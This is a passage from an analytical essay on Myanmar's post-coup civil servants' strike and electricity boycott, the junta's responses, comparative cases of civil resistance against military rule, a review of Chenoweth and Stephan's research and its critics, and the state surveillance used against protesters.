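The next day, doctors in Mandalay and several other cities posted a statement on Facebook saying they would not work under the military. By 3 February, staff at more than 110 public hospitals and health departments had joined them, according to the anonymous briefing paper *The Centrality of the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM) in Myanmar's Post-Coup Era* (New Mandala, 2021). People soon called this the Civil Disobedience Movement. It also included street protests and consumer boycotts, but the civil servants' refusal to work was its core.

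Teachers and university staff followed, wearing red ribbons. Walkouts by transport, finance and bank employees closed the railways, the international airports, border trade and most of the banking system. Ward officials, who represent the state in each neighbourhood, hung "CDM office" posters on their doors, and in some townships of Yangon and Mandalay every ward office joined. This was surprising because retired army personnel make up most of the officials' department.

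Up to 80 percent of staff at the Ministry of Electricity and Energy stopped work, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Unpaid power bills put junta finances on the line*. In one Mandalay township office, only four of the 97 employees stayed. The strikers kept repairing power lines but refused to read meters, send out bills or accept payments.

An analyst quoted by TRT World in late February thought the strike could work without the whole bureaucracy joining, as long as it stopped the military from collecting and distributing revenue. The state-owned Myanmar Economic Bank, which pays government salaries and pensions, had already lost many staff, and state media had to deny that wages would go unpaid.

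### How many took part

In the third week after the coup, the UN special rapporteur on Myanmar estimated that three-quarters of the country's roughly one million public employees were on strike. In August, the finance minister of the National Unity Government (NUG), a rival government formed by the junta's opponents in April, put the number of strikers at just over 410,000. A month later, *Myanmar's Civil Disobedience Movement* (2021), published by the NUG, gave a figure of 417,060.

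The NUG had an incentive to overstate the number of committed strikers, so its estimate of three-quarters was probably too high. The figure may have been closer to the share of people absent from work that week, whether or not they were on strike. No trains were running, protesters were blocking the entrances of government offices, and the pandemic had kept the universities shut for a year. Some of the absent also went back once ministries set deadlines and began dismissing people.

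The NUG's total also looks doubtful. It includes about 300,000 strikers in education. In May the Myanmar Teachers' Federation had counted 60 percent of 35,000 university staff and 27 percent of 450,000 schoolteachers, or about 142,000 people, and it reported that the ministries had suspended a similar number. Using the federation's figure would cut the national total to about 260,000, although more teachers may have joined when schools reopened in June. Free Malaysia Today's *Myanmar junta calls coup-protesting civil servants back to work* (2026) gives only "tens of thousands", which is hard to reconcile with the suspensions in education. Strikers most likely made up between a quarter and two-fifths of all public employees.

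Participation was highest in some of the ethnic-minority states. In Chin State, in the west, 72 percent of civil servants had joined the strike by September, according to New Mandala. Across the country, most strikers held junior posts, though hundreds of deputy directors, assistant directors and staff officers also took part.

### Unpaid bills and empty banks

People outside the civil service withheld money from the military government. Restaurants and supermarkets stopped collecting commercial tax, many firms stopped paying income tax, and so few people bought state lottery tickets that the draw could not go ahead. A committee of elected members of parliament, which later helped form the NUG, declared all taxes suspended until the end of September 2021.

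The electricity boycott was the largest of these refusals. Before the coup, customers paid more than 97 percent of what they owed. *In the Dark*, a World Bank study of the power sector (Seong, Myoe Myint and Aliyev 2023), estimates that the unpaid share of revenue rose to a peak of 45 percent in November 2021. The junta's opponents claimed far more. The NUG's finance minister said that 98 percent of customers in Yangon were refusing to pay and that the junta had lost 2 trillion kyat, or about a billion dollars, in seven months (Radio Free Asia, *Electricity Bill Boycott Denies Myanmar Military US $1 Billion in Power Revenues*). According to The Irrawaddy, an anonymous group called the Independent Economists for Myanmar put the loss at 100 billion kyat a month, which comes to about 700 billion over seven months.

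The claims count customers, while the World Bank's figure measures money collected. A factory's bill is worth hundreds of household bills, so the state could still collect more than half its money even if most households refused to pay. Not everyone who failed to pay was boycotting. A business owner in Magway told Frontier Myanmar that he went to pay his February bill and found nobody in the office to take the money.

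By 8 February staff walkouts had closed almost all private bank branches. Customers feared for their savings and tried to withdraw them, so the banks limited withdrawals. Almost a year after the coup, Edwards, Thi Da Myint and colleagues (2022), in *Myanmar Economic Monitor*, found that banknotes were still scarce, although some banks had relaxed their limits. The bank strike probably did more damage to businesses and families than to the army, which could draw on the central bank. Strikers also suffered, because charges took up to a tenth of the money that supporters sent them by mobile phone.

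### What the government lost

Tax collection fell from 6.9 percent of GDP to 4.5 percent in the year to September 2021, according to World Bank estimates reported in Public Finance Focus' *Economic outlook for Myanmar remains 'bleak'*. The economy shrank by 18 percent that year, so the real value of taxes fell by nearly half. The fiscal year began in October 2020, four months before the coup, so collection after February must have been even lower.

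It is hard to say how much of this the refusal caused. Covid-19 was spreading, soldiers were shooting people in the cities, foreign investors were leaving, and the junta repeatedly cut off the internet. In October 2021 firms told the World Bank that they were working at 57 percent of capacity, and firms that sell less owe less tax, even if their owners are willing to pay. The effect on public services is easier to trace. Within three weeks of the coup, Min Aung Hlaing admitted that nearly a third of hospitals had stopped functioning.

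### How the junta broke the strike and the boycott

At first officials promised that strikers could return without punishment and offered promotions and cash to those who stayed. Then, on 14 February, the junta made it a crime to hinder civil servants in their work and added section 505A to the penal code. Police used the section to arrest people without a warrant for criticising the coup or supporting the movement. The UN Human Rights Council (2021) heard that prosecutors had charged at least 992 people under it by September 2021.

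The junta replaced striking electricity workers. By 5 May the electricity ministry had dismissed 3,712 employees, according to a list that Frontier could confirm only for urban Mandalay. Two-thirds of them worked for the enterprises that sell electricity, which suggests that the junta most wanted to restore its income. It then hired new staff to read meters and take payments, mainly in townships under martial law. Reading a meter takes little training. The junta failed, however, to keep its promise to restore the hospitals with military doctors and nurses.

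Many civil servants lived in government housing, so dismissal could cost them their homes. The authorities evicted thousands, including about 1,000 railway workers and their families. An electricity worker whom Frontier calls Thura had nine days to leave after 14 years' service. Doctors lost their licences, and private hospitals were ordered not to employ them. Security forces used informers, hotlines and night raids to find strikers, and they took 76 people hostage to pressure relatives in the opposition, some of them civil servants. The junta blacklisted absent employees, which kept some of them in hiding for years.

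Customers who refused to pay were harder to punish, because there were millions of them. Thura predicted in 2021 that the ministry would never have enough workers to disconnect everyone. Soldiers in several townships demanded payment at gunpoint that July. In April 2022 the junta ordered officials to step up collection, and crews cut off one house after another in Yangon. Frontier Myanmar's *Electricity boycott buckles in Yangon but powers on in the Dry Zone* describes a retired teacher who held out until the end of October, when she found that only her house had lost power. She paid the 2 million kyat she owed, nearly $1,000 at the official rate. By then very few people in Yangon were still refusing. Disconnected customers had to clear their debts to get the power back, so the junta eventually received much of the money they had withheld.

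Thura's prediction failed because the crews could disconnect households one at a time. Each household risked losing its own electricity, and its neighbours could not prevent it. The boycott lasted only in places such as rural Sagaing and Magway, in the centre of the country, where armed opponents of the junta were fighting the army and bill collectors stayed away because they feared for their lives. Some of those opponents also attacked electricity offices in the cities. A bomb at an office in Mandalay killed an employee and a woman who had come to pay her bill.

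### How the generals paid their way

Myanmar's rulers depend less on taxes than most governments do. The World Bank's *Myanmar Fiscal Monitoring* (2023) estimates total revenue in the year to March 2023 at 22.5 percent of GDP, of which taxes supplied only 5.8 points. Oil and gas enterprises bring in a large part of the rest. Four offshore fields produce almost all the country's gas, and in 2022 they exported about $3.9 billion worth to Thailand and China under long-term contracts. Up to half of that may have reached the government. Striking teachers and railway clerks could not interrupt these sales. The few people who might have, the platform crews and foreign buyers, kept the gas flowing. Jade from the north also brings in money, but so much of it is smuggled or sold privately that nobody has a reliable figure.

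The junta covered most of its deficit by borrowing from the central bank, which amounts to printing money. By the junta's own projections, the bank's share of deficit financing rose from 55 percent in the 2022 fiscal year to 65 percent in 2023. The NUG says that significant numbers of central bank staff had left, but a government that appoints the bank's managers needs only a few of them to approve a loan. Printing money also took value from people who refused to pay tax, because inflation reduced what their cash could buy. Prices rose by 32 percent in the year to September 2022. A dollar cost about 1,300 kyat before the coup and about 4,400 in August 2026, according to DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing blames western sanctions for stagnant economy* (2026).

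The generals also ran a smaller state. Spending on health and education fell from 3.6 percent of GDP in 2020 to 1.8 percent in 2023, and the following year's budget gave the two together about half as much as defence. Striking civil servants drew no salaries, which made these cuts easier. Strikes by teachers and nurses put less pressure on a government that does not much care whether schools and clinics open, because the public needs those services more than the ruler does.

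Russia and China continued to sell the army weapons. By 2023 tax revenue was recovering. In a World Bank survey that April, 57 percent of firms still reported paying no tax in the previous three months, some probably because they had no profits to tax.

### Why few soldiers defected

More than 880 of about 84,000 police officers had joined the movement by early March 2021. By the end of August, people who helped defectors had counted a total of about 2,500 soldiers and police. Another 404 soldiers and 295 police followed between 8 September and 6 October, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor. These figures come from the opposition, which wanted to encourage more defections, but even so they are small.

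Most of the defectors were also poorly placed to stop a crackdown. Many of the police came from state and regional forces, not the battalions that broke up protests. Many of the soldiers had served in the navy, air force, artillery, support units or arms factories. Apart from one acting police colonel, no defector ranked higher than major. No infantry battalion defected as a unit.

Myanmar's soldiers depend on the army for much more than pay. Most live with their families inside military compounds, so a man who deserts leaves his wife and children under his commander's control. The army runs its own hospitals and has large companies whose shares belong to officers, veterans and regiments. It has also fought ethnic-minority rebels since independence in 1948, so many of its men had already treated civilians as enemies before they faced crowds in Yangon. Captain Lin Htet Aung, one of the first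 army officers to defect, said in August 2021 that 50 to 60 soldiers a day were asking him for help to leave. If that is roughly true, many more wanted to leave than managed to.

The regional figures support the idea that local ties matter. Kayah State, in the east, has well under 1% of the country's population but supplied 173 of the first 880 police defectors, about a fifth. These men presumably knew the people they were supposed to arrest.

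Some of the movement's methods may have discouraged defection. From February its supporters ran an online "social punishment" campaign that named and shamed employees who kept working and relatives of military officers, including children living abroad. Some targets closed their businesses or fled their homes, and a few cases ended in murder. New Mandala reports that several senior health workers joined the strike only after their names appeared on the lists. Officers who saw the same lists would have had good reason to fear for their families if the army lost.

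### The cost to strikers and to everyone else

Strikers lived on savings, gifts and odd jobs. One, Thura, sold vegetables. The parliamentary committee paid an estimated 5,000 or more people 50,000 to 100,000 kyat each a month, roughly $35 to $70 at the time. Most of the money came from Burmese living abroad. A scheme in which five to ten neighbours supported each striker had helped about 9,700 people by March 2021. Emigrants revived an informal system of money brokers to avoid the banks. In August a National Unity Government lottery sold 50,000 tickets in an hour and raised 100 million kyat.

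The money raised could not support a strike of that size. Paying the committee's rate to 400,000 people would have cost 20 to 40 billion kyat a month, at least 200 times what the first lottery sale raised. Donations to one of the main funds were already falling by May. Many sympathisers, including the Yangon electricity engineer who described the disconnections to Frontier, never joined the strike because they had families to feed.

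Patients suffered heavily in the third wave of Covid-19, which began in June 2021, when the public health system had largely collapsed. The authorities reported about 300 deaths a day across the country in July, but independent media used information from volunteer funeral services to estimate at least 600 a day in Yangon alone. Many striking doctors had continued to treat people in charity clinics, private homes and by telephone, but the army shut clinics and arrested medical staff. Between February and July, at least 252 attacks on health workers and medical facilities killed 25 people.

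The strike and the repression both contributed to those deaths. Doctors who left public hospitals knew that some patients would go without treatment. In some cities staff went back during the third wave, with little public criticism, and hospitals reopened. But the army chose to prevent strikers from treating patients elsewhere and to take control of oxygen supplies.

Children also lost schooling. About 90 percent of the country's nine million pupils did not enrol when schools reopened in June 2021, because teachers were on strike, parents refused to help the junta present the country as normal, and Covid-19 was spreading.

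### The turn to war

By the end of March 2021 the army was using automatic rifles, machine guns and rocket-propelled grenades against demonstrators, and large protests had stopped. Young people left the cities to train with ethnic armed groups, some of which had been fighting the state for decades. They formed local militias called People's Defence Forces, where defectors worked as instructors. In September the NUG declared war on the junta.

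In late 2023 ethnic armies and these militias launched an offensive that eventually reached the outskirts of Mandalay. China, which wanted order on its border, then brokered truces between the junta and two of the strongest ethnic armies. The remaining fighters lacked weapons and training, and the army regained ground. The Straits Times' *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on* (2026) quotes a militia commander in Sagaing who blamed Chinese pressure for the retreats and said "we lost in politics". The war has killed more than 100,000 people and displaced over 3.5 million.

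The junta held elections in stages, ending in January 2026. One in five townships did not vote, and the parties that had won 90 percent of the seats in 2020 were not on the ballot. The army's party won easily, and in April the new parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president. He has since visited China, India and Laos, and in October Reuters reported that the American government had opened talks with his administration. Myanmar is still under military rule, because the army arranged the vote that made him president. It therefore has not reached even the first step of the outcome scale.

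### Did the refusal fail?

If the civil servants' refusal to work was meant to remove the generals, it failed, though the organisers had expected it to succeed. In February 2021 a university lecturer told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by TRT World, that the military's plan to take power would fail if civil servants did not work. She expected no salary for the foreseeable future and planned to live on her savings, but was not worried about losing her job because she believed democracy would be restored. Within two years the junta had replaced the meter readers, restored much of its tax income and found it could do without many of the teachers.

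The other reading is that the strikers denied the generals a working state but could not bring them down. The evidence for this is good for the first months of 2021. Trains, banks, hospitals and ward offices stopped before any large-scale war began, and the junta spent months trying to get staff back. The opposition NUG also drew on the strikers' skills, building its strongest services, health and education, around them. It appointed the head of a Yangon medical university, himself a striker, as minister for both.

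This reading is harder to test after 2021. Where the state has no tax collectors or schools today, armed groups are usually keeping them out, and the economy has suffered from war, sanctions, power cuts and the earthquake of March 2025. The World Bank's *Myanmar's Economy Shows Tentative Stabilization but Fuel Shock Intensifies Pressures* (2026) estimates that GDP fell by another 2 percent in the last fiscal year. Little of that fall can be due to civil servants who stopped work five years earlier.

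The second reading is still the better one if it refers to the parts of the state that serve the public, which the strike severely damaged for at least a year. The strike barely affected the infantry, the gas exports or the central bank's lending, which Min Aung Hlaing needed to survive. A walkout twice as large among teachers and clerks would probably not have changed this.

On 1 February 2026, the fifth anniversary of the coup, the junta told absent civil servants to contact their old departments and said it was removing names from the blacklists. The offer covers only people whom officials clear of any offence and those who have already served their sentences. It suggests that the government is short of experienced staff, or at least wants to look conciliatory after its election. More than 22,000 political prisoners were still in jail when it was made. Other strikers work in schools and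 clinics in resistance-held areas, many as volunteers. In April 2026, teachers, students and resistance officials at a conference on higher education asked the authorities in those areas to give striking staff salaried posts, according to Karen News' *Calls emerge to pay wages for CDM staff involved in interim education*.

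## What separates the cases that succeeded from those that failed

Military rulers fell in five of the six cases, but civilian pressure also got the armed forces out of government in only two of them, Germany and Thailand.

| Case | Main form of pressure | Did troops obey? | Who withdrew support | Ruler left | Armed forces gave up government | Civilians governing five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
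| Germany 1920 | General strike and civil-service refusal | The rebel brigade did; most of the army waited | Officials, the Reichsbank, finally Lüttwitz's commanders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| El Salvador 1944 | Civic strike | Martínez declined to order troops to fire on the crowds | Cabinet, public employees, business owners | Yes | No | No |
| Greece 1973 | Student occupation and street protest | Yes | Hardline officers under Ioannidis | Yes | Only after the Cyprus defeat | Yes, but because of Cyprus |
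| Thailand 1992 | Street protest | Yes | The king, in effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sudan 2019 | Sit-in, later a general strike | Some soldiers protected the sit-in in April; the RSF obeyed in June | Senior commanders and Gulf backers abandoned Bashir | Yes | No | No |
| Myanmar since 2021 | Civil-service refusal and unpaid bills | Almost all did | Civil servants, bank staff, a few soldiers and police | No | No | No |

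The extent of work stoppages does not explain these results. Myanmar's civil servants kept up by far the longest refusal to work and Min Aung Hlaing is still in power, while Suchinda resigned before any general strike began. Obedient troops did not always save a ruler either. Soldiers cleared the streets of Athens and Bangkok as ordered, but Papadopoulos and Suchinda both lost office within about a week.

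Every ruler who fell had lost the support of commanders, ministers or, in Thailand, the king. Nobody comparable turned against Min Aung Hlaing. A ruler whose commanders, ministers and backers all stay loyal will hardly ever fall, so this pattern is less informative than it looks. But it suggests judging a strike by its effect on those people. The German and Salvadoran strikes changed such people's minds within days, while Myanmar's much larger strike did not.

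The later steps depended more on who took over. In El Salvador, Greece and Sudan, other officers took the ruler's place, and the army went on governing. Germany had a legal government waiting in Stuttgart, and Thailand had organised parties that could contest an election within months. The soldiers in those two countries also had less to give up. Kapp's men had held the ministries for only four days, and Suchinda already governed through party politicians. So it is hard to tell whether the civilians' readiness or the army's weak hold on government made the difference.

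Six cases chosen for their variety cannot settle these questions. They differ in more ways than there are cases, so several explanations fit equally well. All six movements also grew large enough for historians to write about them. The sample excludes protests that police broke up on the first day, so it cannot show how often this kind of pressure works.

### Counting 323 campaigns

The best-known study of this question, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 armed and unarmed campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. According to the encyclopedia entry *Erica Chenoweth*, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

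According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, a campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to enter the list. It counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak and without material aid from abroad. India's independence movement counts as a partial success because the British took more than a year to leave. The definition does not depend on who governs afterwards, so the Salvadoran strike of 1944 and the Sudanese uprising of 2019 would probably both meet it, although officers kept power after each.

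Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the higher success rate of unarmed movements mainly to participation. Joining one involves less physical risk and less moral compromise than joining a guerrilla band, so more people join. A large and varied movement can disrupt daily life more, and its members include more relatives, customers and colleagues of the people the ruler depends on.

The list probably leaves out many failures. An armed revolt makes news whether it wins or loses, but police can break up an unarmed movement before any foreign newspaper notices it. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) cites a search by political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq, who found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the list had gaps, but replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for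 inclusion.

Dworschak also reran the book's eight main regressions, which estimate the effect of nonviolence while holding constant other influences, such as population and the government's military strength. His coefficients matched the originals, but in three of the eight regressions nonviolence was not statistically significant by itself. The book had marked it as significant there because nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when taken together. In one of the two most detailed models, which cover only 134 campaigns, the coefficient for nonviolence is 0.96 with a standard error of 0.53, less than two standard errors from zero. Adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to make the book's main finding, the advantage of nonviolence, statistically indistinguishable from zero, though this does not show that armed campaigns do better.

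Chenoweth and Stephan have a partial answer to this. On their theory, nonviolence works by drawing in more people, so a model that holds the number of participants constant removes much of the effect they want to measure. In a separate test, they counted half the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violence still did not have the higher success rate. But that test did not control for anything else that might affect success.

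Movements may also choose nonviolence where they expect to win. Organisers who know that the conscripts dislike the ruler have good reason to march unarmed, while people facing an army that will certainly shoot may take up arms or stay at home. Nonviolence would then correlate with success without causing it. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, replies that the advantage remains after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military capacity. This weakens the objection, but no dataset records what organisers privately knew about how soldiers felt. Movements can also change method after failing. Myanmar's opposition went to war after soldiers shot protesters, and a researcher has to decide whether to count that as one failed nonviolent campaign, one violent campaign or both.

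Chenoweth and Stephan tried to address this problem with instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding a factor that pushes movements towards nonviolence but affects their success in no other way. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026), Crabtree and Holbein call the assumptions behind these models implausible and the estimates unstable. They also find that the book misreported some results. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for claiming that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but they do not claim that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's publication list in *Data Projects* includes a working paper the two wrote that August, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

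The success rate of unarmed campaigns matters more here than how it compares with that of armed rebellion, but missing failures distort both. If the list omits one failed campaign for every four nonviolent campaigns it includes, the true rate is about 42 percent rather than the published 53. Nobody knows how many failures are missing, so the published rate is best treated as an upper limit for movements that attract at least a thousand people.

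### Forty confrontations with the army

Croissant and colleagues used a later version of the same data to study a narrower question, how the army responds. They started with 79 mainly nonviolent campaigns against a government or its leader, kept the 40 in which the authorities used at least medium-scale repression, and recorded the army's first response to each. Counting the outcomes in their list by type of response gives the following.

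| Army's first response | Episodes | Leader out within a year | Transition to democracy within three years | Democratic after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale force | 19 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Leaders usually lost power whatever the army did, but democracy usually followed only when the army abandoned the leader without taking his place. All six coups removed the leader, as the coups against Papadopoulos and Bashir did, but only Pakistan was a democracy five years later. The list has no five-year result for Burkina Faso in 2014. This pattern supports Sharp's distrust of coups against dictators.

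The figures do not prove that an army's loyalty shift causes democracy. Three of the fifteen shifts were in Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Romania in 1989, when the Soviet Union had stopped protecting its allies, which may explain both the armies' restraint and the elections that followed. The list also records only what happened within a set number of years, not why. Greece in 1973 has the top score on all three measures, although the 1974 Cyprus crisis brought about the last two.

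The type of regime helped predict whether its army would shoot. In Croissant and colleagues' data, the army used large-scale force in nine of twelve confrontations under military regimes, compared with five of fourteen under ruling parties and three of twelve under personal dictators. When officers govern, protesters are challenging the army's own government, so soldiers defend themselves as well as the ruler. With only twelve military cases, though, coding two or three differently would narrow the gap a good deal.

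The army's record of abuses mattered too. Of 25 armies with a history of serious human-rights violations, 14 used large-scale force and only six shifted their loyalty. Of the other 15, five used large-scale force and nine shifted. Officers who have ordered torture or killings can expect a trial if the ruler falls. The pattern has exceptions. Argentina's army had waged a "dirty war" against its own citizens and still gave up power in 1982, while the Chinese army had no such record before it fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989. Fear of trial also helps explain why bargains with generals so often include immunity, as in Thailand and, reportedly, Sudan. Immunity may persuade officers to leave government, but it also lets them keep their military commands.

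Rulers try to secure the army's loyalty in advance, with mixed results. In 28 of the forty episodes, the ruler had a parallel force or agency to watch or balance the regular army, such as Bashir's RSF. The army fought for the ruler in only 12 of those 28, a lower rate than in the episodes without such a force. Armies were more obedient where rulers chose commanders from their own region, sect or ethnic group, using force in 11 of 17 episodes. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy also recruited Sunni soldiers from abroad to control a mostly Shia population.

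A broad movement offered less protection than many activists expect. Croissant and colleagues judged the protesters diverse and fairly similar to the soldiers in 19 of the 21 cases in which the army turned against the ruler, but also in 15 of the 19 in which it opened fire. Personal ties between soldiers and protesters may still matter. Chenoweth often tells how police in Belgrade in 2000 ignored an order to fire on the crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in it. Even when a movement resembles the army as a whole, the unit sent to face it may come from somewhere else, as the replacement troops in Bangkok did in 1992.

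### Do strikes make the difference?

*Striking it Free?* comes closest to isolating the role of workers, using new data on whether national trade unions took part in civil resistance campaigns. Union participation made short-term success more likely and short-term failure less likely, and it improved the chances of democracy afterwards. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed in the short term, but size had no robust association with the risk of failure or with later democracy.

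The difference between having unions and having only large crowds fits the outcomes of the six cases fairly well. A union still has members, funds and recognised leaders after a ruler has gone, so it can threaten to strike again if the new government breaks its promises, whereas a crowd can frighten the ruler's allies for a week and then go home. The German federation could at least bargain with the government it had saved, while Salvadorans had no comparable organisation when officers removed Menéndez in October 1944. Thailand is the exception. Its unions were weak and divided in 1992, yet civilians still governed five years later, and political parties provided much of the organisation that unions provided elsewhere.

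But the study measures union participation, not strikes, so it cannot separate the effect of lost output from everything else unions contribute. Unions may also join movements that already look likely to win. Rulers also influence how strong unions are before protests begin. Bashir and the Thai junta both broke or banned unions in advance, so a country with a functioning national union federation may have a weaker or more tolerant ruler.

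It is hard to tell how much a strike contributed to an outcome, as a recent case in South Korea shows. When the president declared martial law one night in December 2024, the trade unions called people to parliament and by morning were threatening a general strike. In the interview *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (Krugman, 2025), Chenoweth says this threat was enough to persuade the generals and others around the president that the plan would not work. But parliament had voted during the night to end martial law, which gave officers a lawful reason to stop before any strike began. The threat probably helped, but we can't tell from the order of events whether it decided the outcome.

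### The decline since 2010

Chenoweth has since extended the count to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Among the 565 that began and ended in that period, 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded. The nonviolent rate stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34 percent.

Nonviolent campaigns have also become more common, with at least 96 beginning in the 2010s, against 60 in the decade before. A success rate of one in three would give 32 victories from 96 campaigns, about as many as the 30 that a rate of one in two would give from 60. Protest may therefore be bringing down roughly as many governments as before, even though each campaign is more likely to fail.

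The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the web page of a Harvard research group that Chenoweth directs, reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. At first glance, this contradicts the success rate of about a third that Chenoweth also reports.

The two figures count different things. Chenoweth's rate covers campaigns to remove a government or win independence, and counts a campaign as successful once the government falls, whatever comes next. The lab's figure covers only movements that demand democracy. The lab's page does not give a dataset or define defeat, but the lab presumably counts a movement as defeated if it removed a ruler without obtaining democracy. Its figure may also include the years after 2019, since the underlying dataset has kept growing. Chenoweth says in the Ash Center's *Episode One*, a podcast recorded in 2024,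 that the dataset has close to 700 campaigns.

If a third of movements bring down a ruler and a third of those then achieve democracy, about 11 percent succeed at both. The gap between removing a ruler and achieving democracy can be that wide, as Croissant and colleagues' most recent cases show. In the eight confrontations they recorded between 2011 and 2014, the leader left within a year in six, a transition followed within three years in two, and only Tunisia was recorded as a democracy after five. The two Harvard figures are therefore compatible, but the lower rate from Chenoweth's article is the one to use until the lab shows how it counted.

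### Why success became rarer

In 2020 Chenoweth blamed failures more on the movements than on the governments. The movements' average peak size fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent since 2010. But movements in Bahrain and Brunei failed even after mobilising more than 3.5 percent, a level that Chenoweth had earlier found almost always sufficient. Small movements may also be a result of better repression as well as a cause of failure, because a ruler who arrests organisers in the first week keeps the peak low.

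Chenoweth also thinks movements rely too much on marches and too little on general strikes and other noncooperation. Social media make it easy to fill a square at short notice, but they do not build an organisation that can plan, negotiate or support strikers for a month, and they make activists easier to watch. This explanation is persuasive for many recent protests, but it cannot explain Myanmar, where huge numbers of people stopped work within days and set up funds to support the strikers.

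From the 1970s until 2010, 30 to 35 percent of movements had a violent fringe. In the following decade, more than half did. Violence gives a government an excuse to shoot and makes the shooting less likely to backfire. Again, the direction of cause is uncertain, because governments plant provocateurs and protesters are more likely to throw things after police beat them.

Rulers may also have learned how to survive. Waging Nonviolence (2017) summarises earlier work in which Chenoweth describes governments that reward their elites, infiltrate and divide the opposition, and defend their claim to be legitimate. Lethal violence has also become more common, with 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 meeting some, compared with 80 percent between 1900 and 2006. In the 2020 article, Chenoweth accepted that governments might have become better at suppressing movements, but still found changes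 in the movements a more compelling explanation. By 2025, Harvard Magazine reports, Chenoweth saw falling defections, especially among security forces, as an even more significant cause than the reliance on street protest. Governments train soldiers not to sympathise with crowds and purge officers whose loyalty they doubt. Some bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan did from Russia.

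The later view has better support, because armed rebellions have become less successful too. Only 8 percent of violent campaigns have succeeded since 2010. Protesters' overuse of marches and weak organisation can't explain why guerrillas lose more often, so part of the decline must come from something that affects both armed and unarmed campaigns. The likely cause is that governments are better prepared. It is unknown how much of the decline this explains, because the movements and the governments changed in the same years.

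### Military governments and what follows them

Chenoweth and Stephan found nonviolent campaigns just as likely to succeed against repressive regimes as against less repressive ones, according to *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*. This is encouraging for people living under a junta, but the finding comes from the disputed list, and not every repressive government is military. The forty confrontations bear more directly on juntas, although the numbers are very small.

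Officers clearly ran the government in nine of the nineteen crackdowns: Venezuela in 1958, Greece in 1973, Thailand in 1973 and 1992, South Korea in 1980, Pakistan in 1983, Burma in 1988 and 2007, and Nigeria in 1993. This count excludes men such as Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who had long since become personal dictators. The leader left within a year in six of the nine cases, and a transition to democracy followed within three years in four. The other ten crackdowns took place under parties, monarchs and personal dictators. The leader also lost office in six of those, but only Mali's crackdown led to a transition.

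Military governments seem more likely to open fire, but less likely to keep power by doing so. This may be because officers who give up government can still keep their army, ranks, pay and barracks, while a ruling party or family that gives up the state may lose everything. Defeat abroad can also make leaving more attractive. The Greek junta handed over power after Cyprus, and the Argentine junta did so after losing the Falklands War. In both cases, a foreign army did much to bring civilians to power.

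The same fallback makes civilian rule fragile. Croissant and colleagues found that even armies that had sided with the protesters often kept privileges or a veto over important decisions after the transition. In South Korea, soldiers overthrew the new democracy in 1961, a year after the army defected. Argentina and the Philippines had repeated coup attempts and mutinies. The armies that gained no special position were mostly in former communist countries, where soldiers had never had much political power, an advantage that countries leaving military rule lack.

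Harvard Magazine reports a more hopeful finding from Chenoweth and Stephan, that nonviolent campaigns were ten times as likely as violent ones to produce a democracy within five years. But civil wars are a low standard for comparison, and in 22 of the 40 confrontations the country was not a democracy five years later. Five years is also a short period to judge by, since an army can wait longer than that to retake power. Thailand easily met the five-year standard in 1997, but its generals took power again nine years later.

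## Surveillance and automated policing already used against protest

If governments have become better prepared for protest since 2010, surveillance is probably part of the reason. Police can now search millions of faces, phone records and identity files in seconds. This helps them find a movement's organisers after a protest and can deter people from joining the next one. It might also allow substitution, in which AI systems or other machines do the work of people a ruler depends on. Only substitution would free a ruler from the risk that those people defect, because a policeman with better information can still refuse an order.

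### Myanmar's monitoring system

Myanmar's generals inherited some of their surveillance equipment from the government they overthrew. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), the authorities switched on 335 Huawei cameras with face and number-plate recognition in the capital, Naypyidaw, on 14 December 2020, seven weeks before the coup.

Facial recognition cameras can identify only people whose faces are on file, and Myanmar's files were poor. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) describes population records scattered across paper archives full of errors and duplicates. In 2022 the immigration ministry began uploading these records, which it said covered 52 million citizens. According to the Myanmar Internet Project, the junta claimed by August 2023 to have collected biometric data from 7 million people, which would be fewer than one in seven citizens.

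In March 2022 Myanmar's junta ordered all mobile users to re-register their SIM cards with an identity number, an address and a photograph of their face, according to Human Rights Myanmar. Many Rohingya, a largely stateless Muslim minority, lost phone service because they had no identity cards. *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase* (Mint and Bamrungchok, 2026) reports that the military has since combined identity, SIM, census and banking records in one system.

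Police could combine the files to trace a small donation to the donor's home. A bank record shows that one account sent money to another, the SIM register gives the name behind a phone number, and the identity file gives a face and a home address. How far the junta can do this in practice is uncertain. BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents* says officials can monitor bank accounts and people's movements, but attributes this claim to unnamed technology experts.

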